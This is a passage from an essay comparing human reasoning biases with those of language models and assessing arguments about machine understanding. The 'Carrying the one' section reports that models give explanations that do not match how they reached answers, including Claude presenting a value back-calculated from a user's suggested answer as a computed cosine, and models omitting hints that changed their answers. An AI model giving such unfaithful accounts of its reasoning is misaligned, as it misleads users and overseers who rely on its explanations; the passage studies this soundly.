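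People also judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion. Suppose all nurses drink water, and some people who drink water are toddlers. It plainly does not follow that some nurses are toddlers. If some people who drink water are tired, it does not follow that some nurses are tired either, but many people accept this argument because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is one kind of content effect, in which a problem's subject matter affects how well people judge its logic.

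Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured belief bias in three experiments in 1983. Over all three, participants accepted invalid arguments 71 per cent of the time when the conclusions were believable and 10 per cent of the time when they were unbelievable. Lampinen and colleagues report a figure of 90 per cent for believable conclusions, which matches the first experiment.

### Reasons that people make up

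In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. They may have been right that the rightmost pair seemed better to them, but they did not know why.

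In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants saw two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and this failure to notice is called choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice, occasionally by citing a feature found only in the face they had rejected.

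Wu found the same thing with text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and four times each they were asked to justify the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. One participant, who had preferred an answer about why people link Lucifer with Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

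The figure of 91 per cent probably overstates how blind the participants were. Forty per cent of them showed some awareness of the trick, including nine who did not object to any of the swaps but later described the trick in a questionnaire. Someone doing online work for a fee may notice an error and decide it is not worth mentioning.

Split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, provide striking examples of confabulation. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to only the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to only the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken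 and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had seen the shovel but not the snow. Researchers have studied few such patients, so it is hard to know how far this applies to people with intact brains.

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

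People may have an illusion of understanding because they count something as known if they could easily look it up, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general, rather than showing them a particular gap in what they know about, for example, zips.

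### Improvising and arguing

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater draws a much stronger conclusion from findings like these. He argues that people have no store of hidden beliefs and motives to consult when asked for their reasons, and that they improvise an answer guided by what they remember saying and doing before. Those memories keep the answers fairly consistent, so they seem to come from stored beliefs and motives.

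Wu's paper contains evidence both for and against this thesis. Earlier researchers found that after people had defended a swapped choice of face or a reversed political opinion, their later preferences shifted in the same direction, as one would expect if people infer their preferences partly from what they think they chose. However, some of Wu's participants missed a swap and still gave reasons that fitted their original answer, so part of their first judgement had survived.

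Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a narrower role for self-report in 1980, arguing that people can accurately report the steps they hold in mind while solving a problem. For example, someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one can usually say so. In the stocking experiment, researchers asked shoppers about a cause they had never attended to. The results don't establish that people invent their reasons when they have just worked through them deliberately, and Chater's thesis needs evidence about those cases too.

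In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber ask why people would have evolved to reason so badly. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for justifying ourselves to others and judging the justifications others give us. If so, we would expect people to be lazy and one-sided about their own arguments and much more demanding about other people's.

In 2016, Mercier and a team led by Emmanuel Trouche tested this by adapting the choice blindness experiment. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument. Groups also do much better than individuals on Wason's cards. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of individuals found the right answer, compared with 75 per cent of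 groups.

These results support the prediction about how people treat arguments, but they are weaker evidence about how reasoning evolved. Reasoning might have evolved for some other purpose and still work better in groups, because a group needs only one member who sees the answer and can explain it. The card task is ideal for this because anyone can check the explanation. Groups have a smaller advantage when nobody can demonstrate that an answer is right.

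### How far the human findings hold

Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many of these errors come from the way psychologists frame the problems, because people handle frequencies better than the probability of a single event. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. Only 22 per cent of his participants committed the conjunction fallacy, far fewer than when the question is about probability. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about this, designed experiments with Barbara Mellers in 2001 and still found the fallacy under some frequency wordings.

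Some apparent errors may also be sensible interpretations. When Mary tells Paul that he will get €50 if he mows the lawn, most people take her to mean that he will get it only if he mows the lawn. This does not strictly follow from her words, but anyone who failed to infer it would misunderstand her. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 313 speakers of four languages and found that they drew this inference over 88 per cent of the time.

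This reading of "if" can only partly excuse the usual answer to Wason's problem. Someone who takes the rule to mean "D if, and only if, 3" has a good reason to turn over the 3, because a letter other than D on the back would break that rule. But then they should turn over all four cards, including the 7. Most people leave the 7 alone, which is a mistake on either reading.

Several findings have also turned out weaker than they first appeared. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects on more than 6,000 people. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, was stronger than in the original studies. Framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as losses rather than gains, was about half its original size. Earlier studies had reported that glimpsing a flag or money influenced people, but the retest found neither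 effect. Lampinen and colleagues note that some studies of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is, have found the opposite. They describe content effects as notably consistent by comparison.

People can also recognise these errors once someone points them out. Most accept the answer to the card problem when they see why a D behind the 7 matters, and Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, say that adults recognise the illusion of explanatory depth in themselves by trying to explain. But recognising an error does not always remove the temptation to make it. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer about Linda, but a little voice in his head kept insisting that she could not be just a bank teller. He could still overrule the voice, but a test that records only first answers will miss that ability.

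### The same problems for language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new versions of these problems to avoid contamination and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. Both the people and the models judged arguments better when the believability of the conclusion supported the logic. Both also tended to do better on realistic card problems than on abstract ones. Overall, the people did no better on the card problems than if they had picked two cards at random. Only the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on the realistic problems.

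Since then, the strongest models have lost much of their belief bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) measured this bias in 14 models by subtracting each model's accuracy when belief and logic conflicted from its accuracy when they agreed. Twelve models had some bias, ranging from under 2 points in the best models to 47 in a weak one. These figures are rough because they counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, although nobody has prior beliefs about such conclusions.

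In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested models on 1,280 arguments whose conclusions were either plainly true or plainly false, like "some dogs are cats". The next table compares the percentage of arguments accepted as valid by two of those models and by the people Evans and colleagues tested in 1983. Each model has two figures, one for answering immediately and one for working step by step first.

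| | People | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56 | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, believable | 71 | 33 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A judge who considered only logic would have identical figures in the first two rows, and also in the last two. Qwen3-14B comes very close to this when it works step by step. The comparison with people is only approximate because they judged different arguments.

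Abe and colleagues found a similar mixture of improvement and lasting bias on Wason's problem. They gave nine models 80 rules about what someone must or must not do and 80 arbitrary ones. Every model did better on the first kind. Qwen3-32B solved 99 per cent of those problems and 60 per cent of the arbitrary ones, far above the usual human rate. Abe and colleagues say the models' errors are broadly consistent with matching bias. Their table supports this for several weaker models, but shows almost no matching bias in the three strongest when the rule contained a "must".

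Working through a problem at length does not remove every bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions that tested six biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number or a mention of money already spent. If the average answer was option $\mu_C$ for the neutral version and $\mu_T$ for the manipulated one, on a scale with $n$ options, the bias score was

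$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. On an 11-point scale, a shift of two options gives a score of 0.2 or −0.2.

Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the human direction. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with five decisions per bias, only the reversal of framing was statistically reliable. The reasoning models were no less biased than their ordinary counterparts, and thinking for longer made no reliable difference. But GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of thought at every setting above zero, so the experiment could only test whether thinking at all made a difference for that model, not whether thinking longer did.

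By contrast, working step by step nearly eliminated belief bias in Bertolazzi and colleagues' models. Similarly, *DERELAB* (2026) reports that extended thinking suppressed confirmation bias in one model, on a benchmark where 17 of 19 model-task combinations showed that bias. A likely explanation is that an argument has steps a model can check, while a management decision often has none that would expose the influence of an irrelevant number. Kraishan reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested it by telling the models to restate the prompt's numbers before answering, but five problems were too few to rule out chance.

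A model can also pass a famous test of bias and fail an unfamiliar version of it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original version of a well-known conjunction problem correctly all 500 times, but answered an adapted version with a different person, job and activist group incorrectly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Across 30 such problems, it committed the fallacy in 54 per cent of its answers. Its perfect score on the original was therefore not evidence that it had a general grasp of the probability rule.

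A model can look more logical than people because it misses what a speaker means. Morosi and colleagues tested 25 models with sentences like Mary's offer to Paul. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the strict logical meaning of "if" and did not draw the ordinary inference that Paul went unpaid. Others, such as Llama 3.3, drew that inference but applied the same reading to "if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", as if the pizza were there only when John was hungry. People drew the sensible conclusion about the pizza only 57 per cent of the time.

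### Carrying the one

When researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, they found a clear mismatch between what the model did and what it said it did. Claude estimates the total and separately works out the last digit, so for 36 + 59 it combined an estimate in the low nineties with a final 5 to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

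This explanation describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, but not what this model did. People who explain sums in writing usually describe the schoolbook method, and training on their text did not require the model's explanations to match its internal arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as positions on a helix and add them by rotation, much as Nanda's small network did.

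The model's written steps can also be misleading when they come before the answer. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude to take the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round the result down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not work out the cosine. It divided the suggested answer by 5 to get about 0.8, and presented that as the cosine. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, it did calculate the answer the way its written steps described.

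In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found an effect in language models that closely resembles the one with the stockings. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A, which made the models more likely to choose A on new questions. The models' explanations almost never mentioned this pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A. Kraishan notes that later reasoning models also usually don't mention the hints that changed their answers.

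*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes two situations that can look alike in a conversation. When a model had chosen at random, it later justified whichever option it had picked. When the researchers had already put a choice and a reason for it into the conversation, the model gave that reason. Models can thus accurately report a reason that appears in the text, but a fluent explanation does not prove that such a reason existed.

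Models also depend on the text when someone misreports their choices. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu removed the models' stated reasons from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false reports rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Removing the reasons significantly increased acceptance in only four of the 15 models, and six still caught nearly every false report, so this result is less typical than Wu's abstract makes it sound.

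People are lenient towards their own arguments, and there is some evidence that a language model can be too. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model was more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. In that case, the model switched answers 33 per cent of the time with the answer visible and 31 per cent with it hidden, and the difference was not significant.

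### One error, several causes

A bias shared by people and language models is weak evidence that they reason in the same way, because the same error can have different causes. Suppose Adam and another student both say that √4 is irrational, Adam because he has applied a proof to a case it doesn't cover, and the other student because she has copied a misprint. They need different help and will make different mistakes later.

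Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could have acquired content effects. Models may have copied them from people, since the training text includes examples of people reasoning badly about absurd premises. Or people and models may have developed the same habit independently because it is useful to both. Believable conclusions are usually true, so relying on believability helps people reason quickly and helps models predict what people will write.

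Different mechanisms could produce the errors in humans and models even if the habit has a common origin, but only for models is there direct evidence here about the mechanism. Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average internal activity when it called arguments valid and subtracted the average when it called them invalid, to get a direction in that activity for validity. They did the same with true and false statements to get a direction for truth. The two directions were very similar, and shifting the model's activity along the truth direction could change its verdict about validity. Separating the directions reduced belief bias, which is good evidence that the overlap causes at least part of the bias in those models.

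A common explanation for belief bias in people is that they accept believable conclusions without much checking and examine unbelievable ones more carefully. Belief would then matter more when the argument is invalid, as it does in the table, where believability raises people's acceptance of invalid arguments by 61 points and of valid ones by 33. When Qwen3-14B answers immediately, the pattern is reversed, with increases of 6 points for invalid arguments and 36 for valid ones. It seldom accepts an invalid argument with a true conclusion, but it often rejects a valid argument with an absurd one. These different mistakes suggest that belief bias works differently in people and in the model.

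Lampinen and colleagues found that their models tended to be more confident about the inferences and arguments that people judged quickly, so similar problems were probably hard for both. But in the card task, people made the matching error more often, while the models more often chose a card like the F, for which the first half of the rule is false. When the models' answers were scored another way, their errors were more human-like in some cases, so this difference is less certain than the one in the table.

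Models that share a human bias can help test explanations of it. Leda Cosmides proposed in 1989 that people do well on problems like the drinking-age one because evolution gave them a special ability to detect cheats. Language models also do better on these problems without that evolutionary history, so the effect does not require a specialised ability. People may still have one, and the models may have learned the pattern from what those people wrote.

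## The argument from human imitation to machine understanding

Overimitation, belief bias and confabulation are embarrassing for people, but defenders of machine understanding have found a use for them in the parity argument. Set out in full, it is short:

1. Human reasoning is largely imitative, biased and derivative.
2. People nevertheless understand many things.
3. So being largely imitative, biased and derivative does not rule out understanding.

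The argument is valid, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that something never happens. Let $F(x)$ mean that $x$ has these features and $U(x)$ that $x$ understands. Then

$$\exists x\,\big(F(x)\wedge U(x)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\,\forall x\,\big(F(x)\to\neg U(x)\big).$$

One person who both imitates and understands would therefore be enough, so premise 1 claims more than the argument needs. But the imitation and the understanding have to concern the same thing. If a man copies his tax return from his brother and understands carburettors, that doesn't show whether copying is compatible with understanding. Much of the evidence for premise 1 has this weakness. The women who prepare manioc, for example, follow an inherited recipe that they need not understand. Wendy is a better example, because she learned from other people the proof that √2 is irrational, and she understands it.

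### Three conclusions

Wendy's case directly refutes only the objection that language models imitate and therefore do not understand. That objection assumes that imitation excludes understanding, and she is a counterexample. A critic can still claim that imitation is a reason for doubt, and the parity argument does not refute this weaker claim. A teacher who discovers that a student copied her homework should not conclude that the student doesn't understand the proof, but the homework is no longer much evidence that she does.

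The fact that people also imitate does not show that language models understand, although some people conclude that it does. A photocopier imitates more faithfully than any person, yet nobody credits it with understanding for that reason. The argument also needs the premise that language models have whatever makes people understand. For Leyton-Brown and Shoham that would be good enough answers, for Queloz and Beckmann the right internal structure, and for Searle the causal powers of a brain. Researchers can support this premise only by testing models and looking inside them.

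Others conclude that people understand less than they suppose, which requires the premise that imitation and bias reduce understanding. Imitation could reduce understanding without abolishing it, but the reduction would presumably apply to models too. A better argument for the same conclusion doesn't involve machines. Rozenblit and Keil found that participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain how things work.

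A more radical critic could keep the assumption that imitation excludes understanding and conclude that nobody understands anything. This argument is also valid, but it rejects premise 2. We have much better reason to believe that Wendy understands her proof than to believe any theory that implies she cannot.

### "Largely" is not "wholly"

A critic can accept that human reasoning is largely imitative but object that a language model's reasoning is entirely imitative. People do some reasoning that they did not copy, as the first person to discover that √2 is irrational must have done. If understanding lies in that part of human thought, and models have no such part, then the comparison fails.

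The best reply is that understanding and originality are different things. Wendy understands the proof thoroughly though she added nothing to it, while the first person to leave manioc standing for two days may have had no idea what this did. The word "wholly" is also wrong for models that developers have trained on checked answers, because that training gives them no human text to match. The critic can still argue that models lack something in human thinking that people do not copy, which would be a more interesting objection but a different one from the objection that models imitate.

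### What "imitation" means

A child who copies an adult's use of a stick sees the adult acting for a reason, and often wants to please the adult or join in. Pretraining involves none of this. If "imitation" refers to the child's behavior in premise 1 but to pretraining in the objection to language models, the parity argument rests on an equivocation.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" is similarly ambiguous. In *GPT’s Very Inhuman Mind*, Cohn-Gordon calls it a "deepity". This is Daniel Dennett's word for a claim that seems profound because it has two readings, one true but trivial and the other important but false. On the trivial reading, a model produces words as a probabilistic function of earlier words and other data, and one could say the same of a person. On the important reading, a model can answer a question correctly only if it has seen that question before. Cohn-Gordon thinks this is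 plainly false of ChatGPT, because it could translate a sentence into "the language spoken in the country of which Madrid is the capital".

He aims this at the critics, but it also undermines Altman's joke. "So r u" is true only on the trivial reading, so it doesn't challenge a critic who relies on the important one.

A defender can repair the argument by pointing out that people and models both get most of their abilities from what other people have said and done. That is a good answer to the complaint that everything in a language model is second-hand, but it doesn't address the view that understanding needs a purpose or a conversation with another mind, because children have those when they imitate. Bender and colleagues made an argument of this kind in 2021, and defenders have to answer it separately.

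### Judging people at their best

Understanding is a capacity, and we usually judge capacities by what someone can do under good conditions. Stephen Jay Gould was drawn to the wrong answer in the Linda problem but rejected it. So although most people choose the wrong cards in Wason's problem, they may understand "if" and not be using what they know. If so, the critic says, we can learn little from human bias about a model that fails because it has no such understanding to use.

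In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply that the same distinction between competence and performance should apply to language models. Their simplest example is models' difficulty counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is more like a problem with eyesight than a failure of thought.

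They also compare an error in models with the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to prompt its usual answer too quickly.

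A defender could use this reply to explain away any failure as a lapse in performance, so each such explanation needs its own test. If tokens cause the counting error, a model should do better when someone spells the word out with spaces. If haste causes the error about the surgeon, a prompt to reread the riddle should help, as it helps people who have fallen for the question about Moses.

Judging by best performance can also be too generous, because a model that has memorised the test can write the same perfect proof that Mei writes at her best.

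### Our own case

Premise 2 is easy to accept partly because each of us can start from our own understanding. Other people have the same kind of brain and learned to speak in much the same way, so we presume that they understand too. A language model differs from us in both respects, so a critic who wants more evidence that it understands need not be applying a double standard.

In reply, Grzankowski and colleagues quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen pal. We would infer that the pen pal had a mind without ever seeing them, so it would be arbitrary to withdraw that judgement on learning that a machine wrote the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues think we should attribute a mind by default to anything that converses coherently, then look for reasons to withdraw the attribution. They say that having a circulatory system seems irrelevant to whether something has a mind.

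Gilestro adds that people credit octopuses with intelligence for solving problems, even though octopuses separated from our lineage over 600 million years ago and evolved their nervous systems independently. But he also relies on the primatologist Frans de Waal's argument that when "two related species" act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. That argument applies to species with a common ancestor, and language models share no ancestor with humans.

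A more important difference than ancestry is that the octopus, unlike a language model, has not read thousands of descriptions of how to open a jar. A model has also read a great many letters, and its developers trained it to continue such text, so that training, rather than understanding, might explain the letters it writes. This possibility hardly arose for Harnad's pen pal. It weakens the default for models, and it does so regardless of what they are made of.

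The presumption in favour of people is best treated as a matter of starting odds. Suppose a teacher thinks the odds that a model understands proofs like Wendy's are 1 to 100. One answer as good as the one about √12, which was 50 times likelier with understanding than without it, would raise them to 1 to 2. Three such answers would give

$$\frac{1}{100}\times 50^3 = 1250,$$

or odds of 1,250 to 1 in favour. The multiplication assumes that the three answers are independent. If the model might have read a web page that covers all three numbers, the later answers add much less than the first. A reasonable sceptic can therefore start with low odds, insist on new problems, and still change her mind.

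### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro argues that many critics cannot change their minds. The trap is to define genuine intelligence so that certain entities can never qualify. Someone in the trap starts with zero odds that such an entity is intelligent, and because evidence multiplies the starting odds, they stay at zero. That person then has to treat every impressive answer as imitation.

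Gilestro offers seven tests for detecting the trap and says an argument that fails several is probably a rationalisation. For each test, the last column of the table gives a reasonable position that the test would flag.

| Test | Question for the critic | A reasonable position it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | Searle's thesis that a program is never enough, which he supports with a thought experiment |
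| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Insisting on new problems because a model may have read the old ones |
| Goal-post | Did you change the criteria after a system met them? | Giving up small talk as a test after seeing what judges reward |
| Mechanism | Is your objection about how the system works, not what it does? | Doubting that the orbit network had learned gravity, although it predicted orbits well |
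| Environmental exposure | Do you treat learning as contamination? | Discounting a good mark from a student who had seen the exam paper |
| Invisible absence | Do you say that something unobservable is missing? | Denying intelligence to Block's table of stored conversations |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the system is? | Saying that a photocopier does not understand what it copies |

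Gilestro accepts that a legitimate critique may have some of these features, so the last column does not refute him. But it means his checklist can't replace examining the argument.

The mechanism test is especially hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. He cites the Othello network's internal board and the small network's method of adding on a clock as evidence that models do more than imitate. If what researchers find inside a network can support the claim that it understands, such findings must also be able to weaken that claim.

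Gilestro's charge that the critics' criteria are unfalsifiable is much too broad. He calls the contamination objection "unfalsifiable by design", but later in the same paper he praises researchers who had a system built on Google's Gemini attempt 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The system produced five solutions that seemed new, and the researchers searched its written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved them. Gilestro correctly concludes that contamination "can be empirically investigated", which contradicts his earlier claim.

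He also complains that critics keep moving the goalposts. But if critics abandoned each test after a system passed it, each test was falsifiable. The complaint has to be that the same people who promised to draw a conclusion if a machine passed then refused to draw it. That is sometimes hard to show. Searle and Block rejected Turing's test around 1980, more than 40 years before GPT-4.5 passed it. And when people stopped treating chess as proof of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they had learned that a machine can play it superbly by searching through moves.

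Gilestro's criticism applies better to the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. By Gilestro's account, Floridi pointed in 2023 to language models' failures in simple mathematics and logic and their inability to pass Turing's test. As models improved on these, he argued instead from how they work. He holds that intelligence requires handling meanings and that models handle only the form of text, so no answer could count in their favour. Gilestro is right that this settles the matter by classification. Yet we can partly investigate whether a model represents anything beyond form, as the experiment with Claude and preeclampsia showed.

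In a 2025 study, Edoardo Loru and colleagues asked six models and a group of people to judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sources, while the people did no better than chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Loru and colleagues nevertheless warned that the models relied on word associations and only simulated judgement. Gilestro objects that they never specify what would count as real judgement.

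That is a fair complaint about the paper, but a test would be easy to add. A model that relies on an outlet's reputation should do well on famous outlets and badly on a site that opened last week. If it does well on both, the objection is much weaker. Gilestro himself says that whether models fail on unfamiliar cases is an empirical question.

Gilestro says that a position no evidence could falsify lies outside rational inquiry. His own view fails this standard, because no experiment could show whether understanding is a functional capacity or whether it requires a body. These are claims about what understanding is, and philosophers test them by asking what they imply about cases like Wendy and the lookup table. Each can still lead to empirical work, since researchers can check whether a system has the capacity or the body.

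### Jefferson and Phillis Wheatley

Gilestro's main historical example is the poet Phillis Wheatley. A slave ship brought her from West Africa to Boston in 1761, when she was about seven. She learned English and Latin in the household that had bought her, and in 1773 she published a volume of poems in London. According to Gilestro, Thomas Jefferson dismissed her as an "ape of genius" who could imitate the forms of poetry. Gilestro adds that Jefferson did not call her verse technically deficient, because it was not. If so, Jefferson would be a clear example of the trap, since he would have admitted that she performed well but denied that this meant anything.

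Jefferson's words do not support this. In Query XIV of *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", and that her published compositions were "below the dignity of criticism". He added that the heroes of the *Dunciad*, Alexander Pope's satire on bad writers, were to her "as Hercules to the author of that poem". Pope was very small and frail, so the joke is that London's worst poets towered over Wheatley as Hercules would have towered over Pope.

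Jefferson called the poems bad, and with great contempt, but the passage contains neither the phrase "ape of genius" nor any charge of imitation.

Jefferson was certainly prejudiced. He called his view that black people were inferior "a suspicion only" and said a general conclusion would require many observations, but he had already declared that nature, not slavery, was the cause. He gave no example of a bad line by Wheatley. Still, readers can contest a claim that poems are bad, and they did. Richmond (1974), in *The Critics*, recounts that the American clergyman Samuel Stanhope Smith asked how many planters could have written anything as good. The French abbé Henri Grégoire answered Jefferson by printing a selection of the poems.

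Others did call Wheatley an imitator. Richmond quotes a British review that found the poems "merely imitative". Gates (2003), in *Phillis Wheatley on Trial*, quotes the black writer Wallace Thurman, who in 1928 called her "a third-rate imitation" of Pope. But these critics were questioning her originality as a poet, not whether she understood what she was writing.

David Hume would have suited Gilestro's purpose better. In a footnote from the 1750s, he suggested that people admired a learned black man in Jamaica for slender accomplishments, "like a parrot, who speaks a few words plainly".

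Wheatley is more useful as evidence for the parity argument. Richmond agrees that she imitated Pope, and thinks she was the equal of any poet in the colonies. He notes that when she turned the story of David and Goliath into rhyming couplets, she left out both biblical references to Goliath as uncircumcised, probably because of her Puritan surroundings. She was imitating one text in the style of another, and she must have understood both to know what to leave out.

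Gilestro also reports as fact that eighteen prominent Bostonians examined Wheatley in person before vouching for her. His source is Gates, but Gates says he has "often imagined" the scene and that no transcript exists. Brooks (2010), in *Our Phillis, Ourselves*, found "no known record" of any such meeting. The eighteen men signed a statement that "some of the best Judges" had examined her, without saying they had done so themselves.

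The statement is dated 28 October 1772, when leading citizens were busy with an emergency town meeting. A Boston merchant wrote a few months later that Wheatley "had a paper drawn up & signd". Brooks therefore thinks Wheatley organised the statement herself and collected the signatures around the time of the meeting, though this too is partly conjecture. Wheatley's biographer Vincent Carretta also doubts that the men formally examined her, according to the National Constitution Center.

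Wheatley faced a double standard even if the examination never took place. The same merchant reported that a sea captain had been unable to sell the manuscript because people did not believe a black author had written it, and white poets did not need eighteen signatures. But we can learn little about language models from this case. Wheatley was human, so her doubters had every reason to presume that she could understand, and they ignored it. People disagree about whether a language model has earned any such presumption.

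### Explaining answers by training

Gilestro's checklist casts doubt on critics' opinions by explaining how they came to hold them. Critics often cast doubt on a model's answers in the same way, by saying that it produced them only because developers trained it to predict text. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the etiological strategy, and they distinguish arguments about a model's training from arguments about its mechanism. Critics may use either kind to conclude that we don't need a mental state to explain what the model did, or that a mental state could not have been the explanation.

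| | A mental state is unnecessary | A mental state is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models describe experiences because people described theirs in the training text | A model cannot understand language, because it never learned by communicating with anyone |
| Mechanism | Predicting the next token fully explains what looks like an assertion, so there is no need for a belief | A model cannot feel pain, because it only multiplies matrices and has no body |

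To show that a mental state is unnecessary, the critic must establish that the explanations with and without it compete, and that the one without it is better. Grzankowski and colleagues think such explanations often do not compete. A neurologist could describe everything that happened in Wendy's brain while she worked out that √12 is irrational, and it would still be true that she reasoned about factors of 3. Likewise, a description of a model's calculations leaves open whether they amount to reasoning.

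Training a network to predict the next token gives it many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of a syllogism is a logic task. A network may fail to learn arithmetic from such examples, but nothing about the training objective prevents it from learning.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations do compete when a model says that it has conscious experiences. The difference seems to be that a model can describe pain convincingly by writing the sort of thing people write, whether or not it feels anything, but it cannot reliably get new sums right in that way. Training on human text therefore undermines a model's reports about itself much more than its answers to unfamiliar problems.

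When the explanations compete, critics usually say that theirs is simpler. Gilestro argues that attributing understanding is simpler, because someone who sees every sign of understanding and still denies it must believe in a hidden extra ingredient. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that simplicity matters only when explanations are otherwise equally good, and that "it was trained to predict the next token" is a poor explanation because it fits every possible output. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model can reason about other people's beliefs predicts success on other tasks that require such reasoning.

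This criticism is fair to the slogan but less so to explanations that mention particular training data. Someone who knows that the surgeon riddle is common online can predict that a model will give the usual answer to an altered version. Grzankowski and colleagues would say that the prediction comes from an additional hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns. They are right, but the critic can add that hypothesis and test it, and a good debunking argument has to be that specific.

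Arguments that a mental state is impossible can succeed. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so the trail does not depict him, however closely it resembles him. Bender and colleagues' argument about communicative intent has a similar structure.

Grzankowski and colleagues ask how Bender and colleagues know that a model has no picture of its reader, since it might form one while learning to predict what people write or to please the people who rate it. They also ask why a history of communicating should be necessary for understanding. They are right that Bender and colleagues have not proved either point. But Grzankowski and colleagues put the whole burden of proof on the critics, which is reasonable only if we already accept their default of attributing a mind to anything that converses well. Someone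 who thinks this default is weak for a system trained on conversations can leave the question open.

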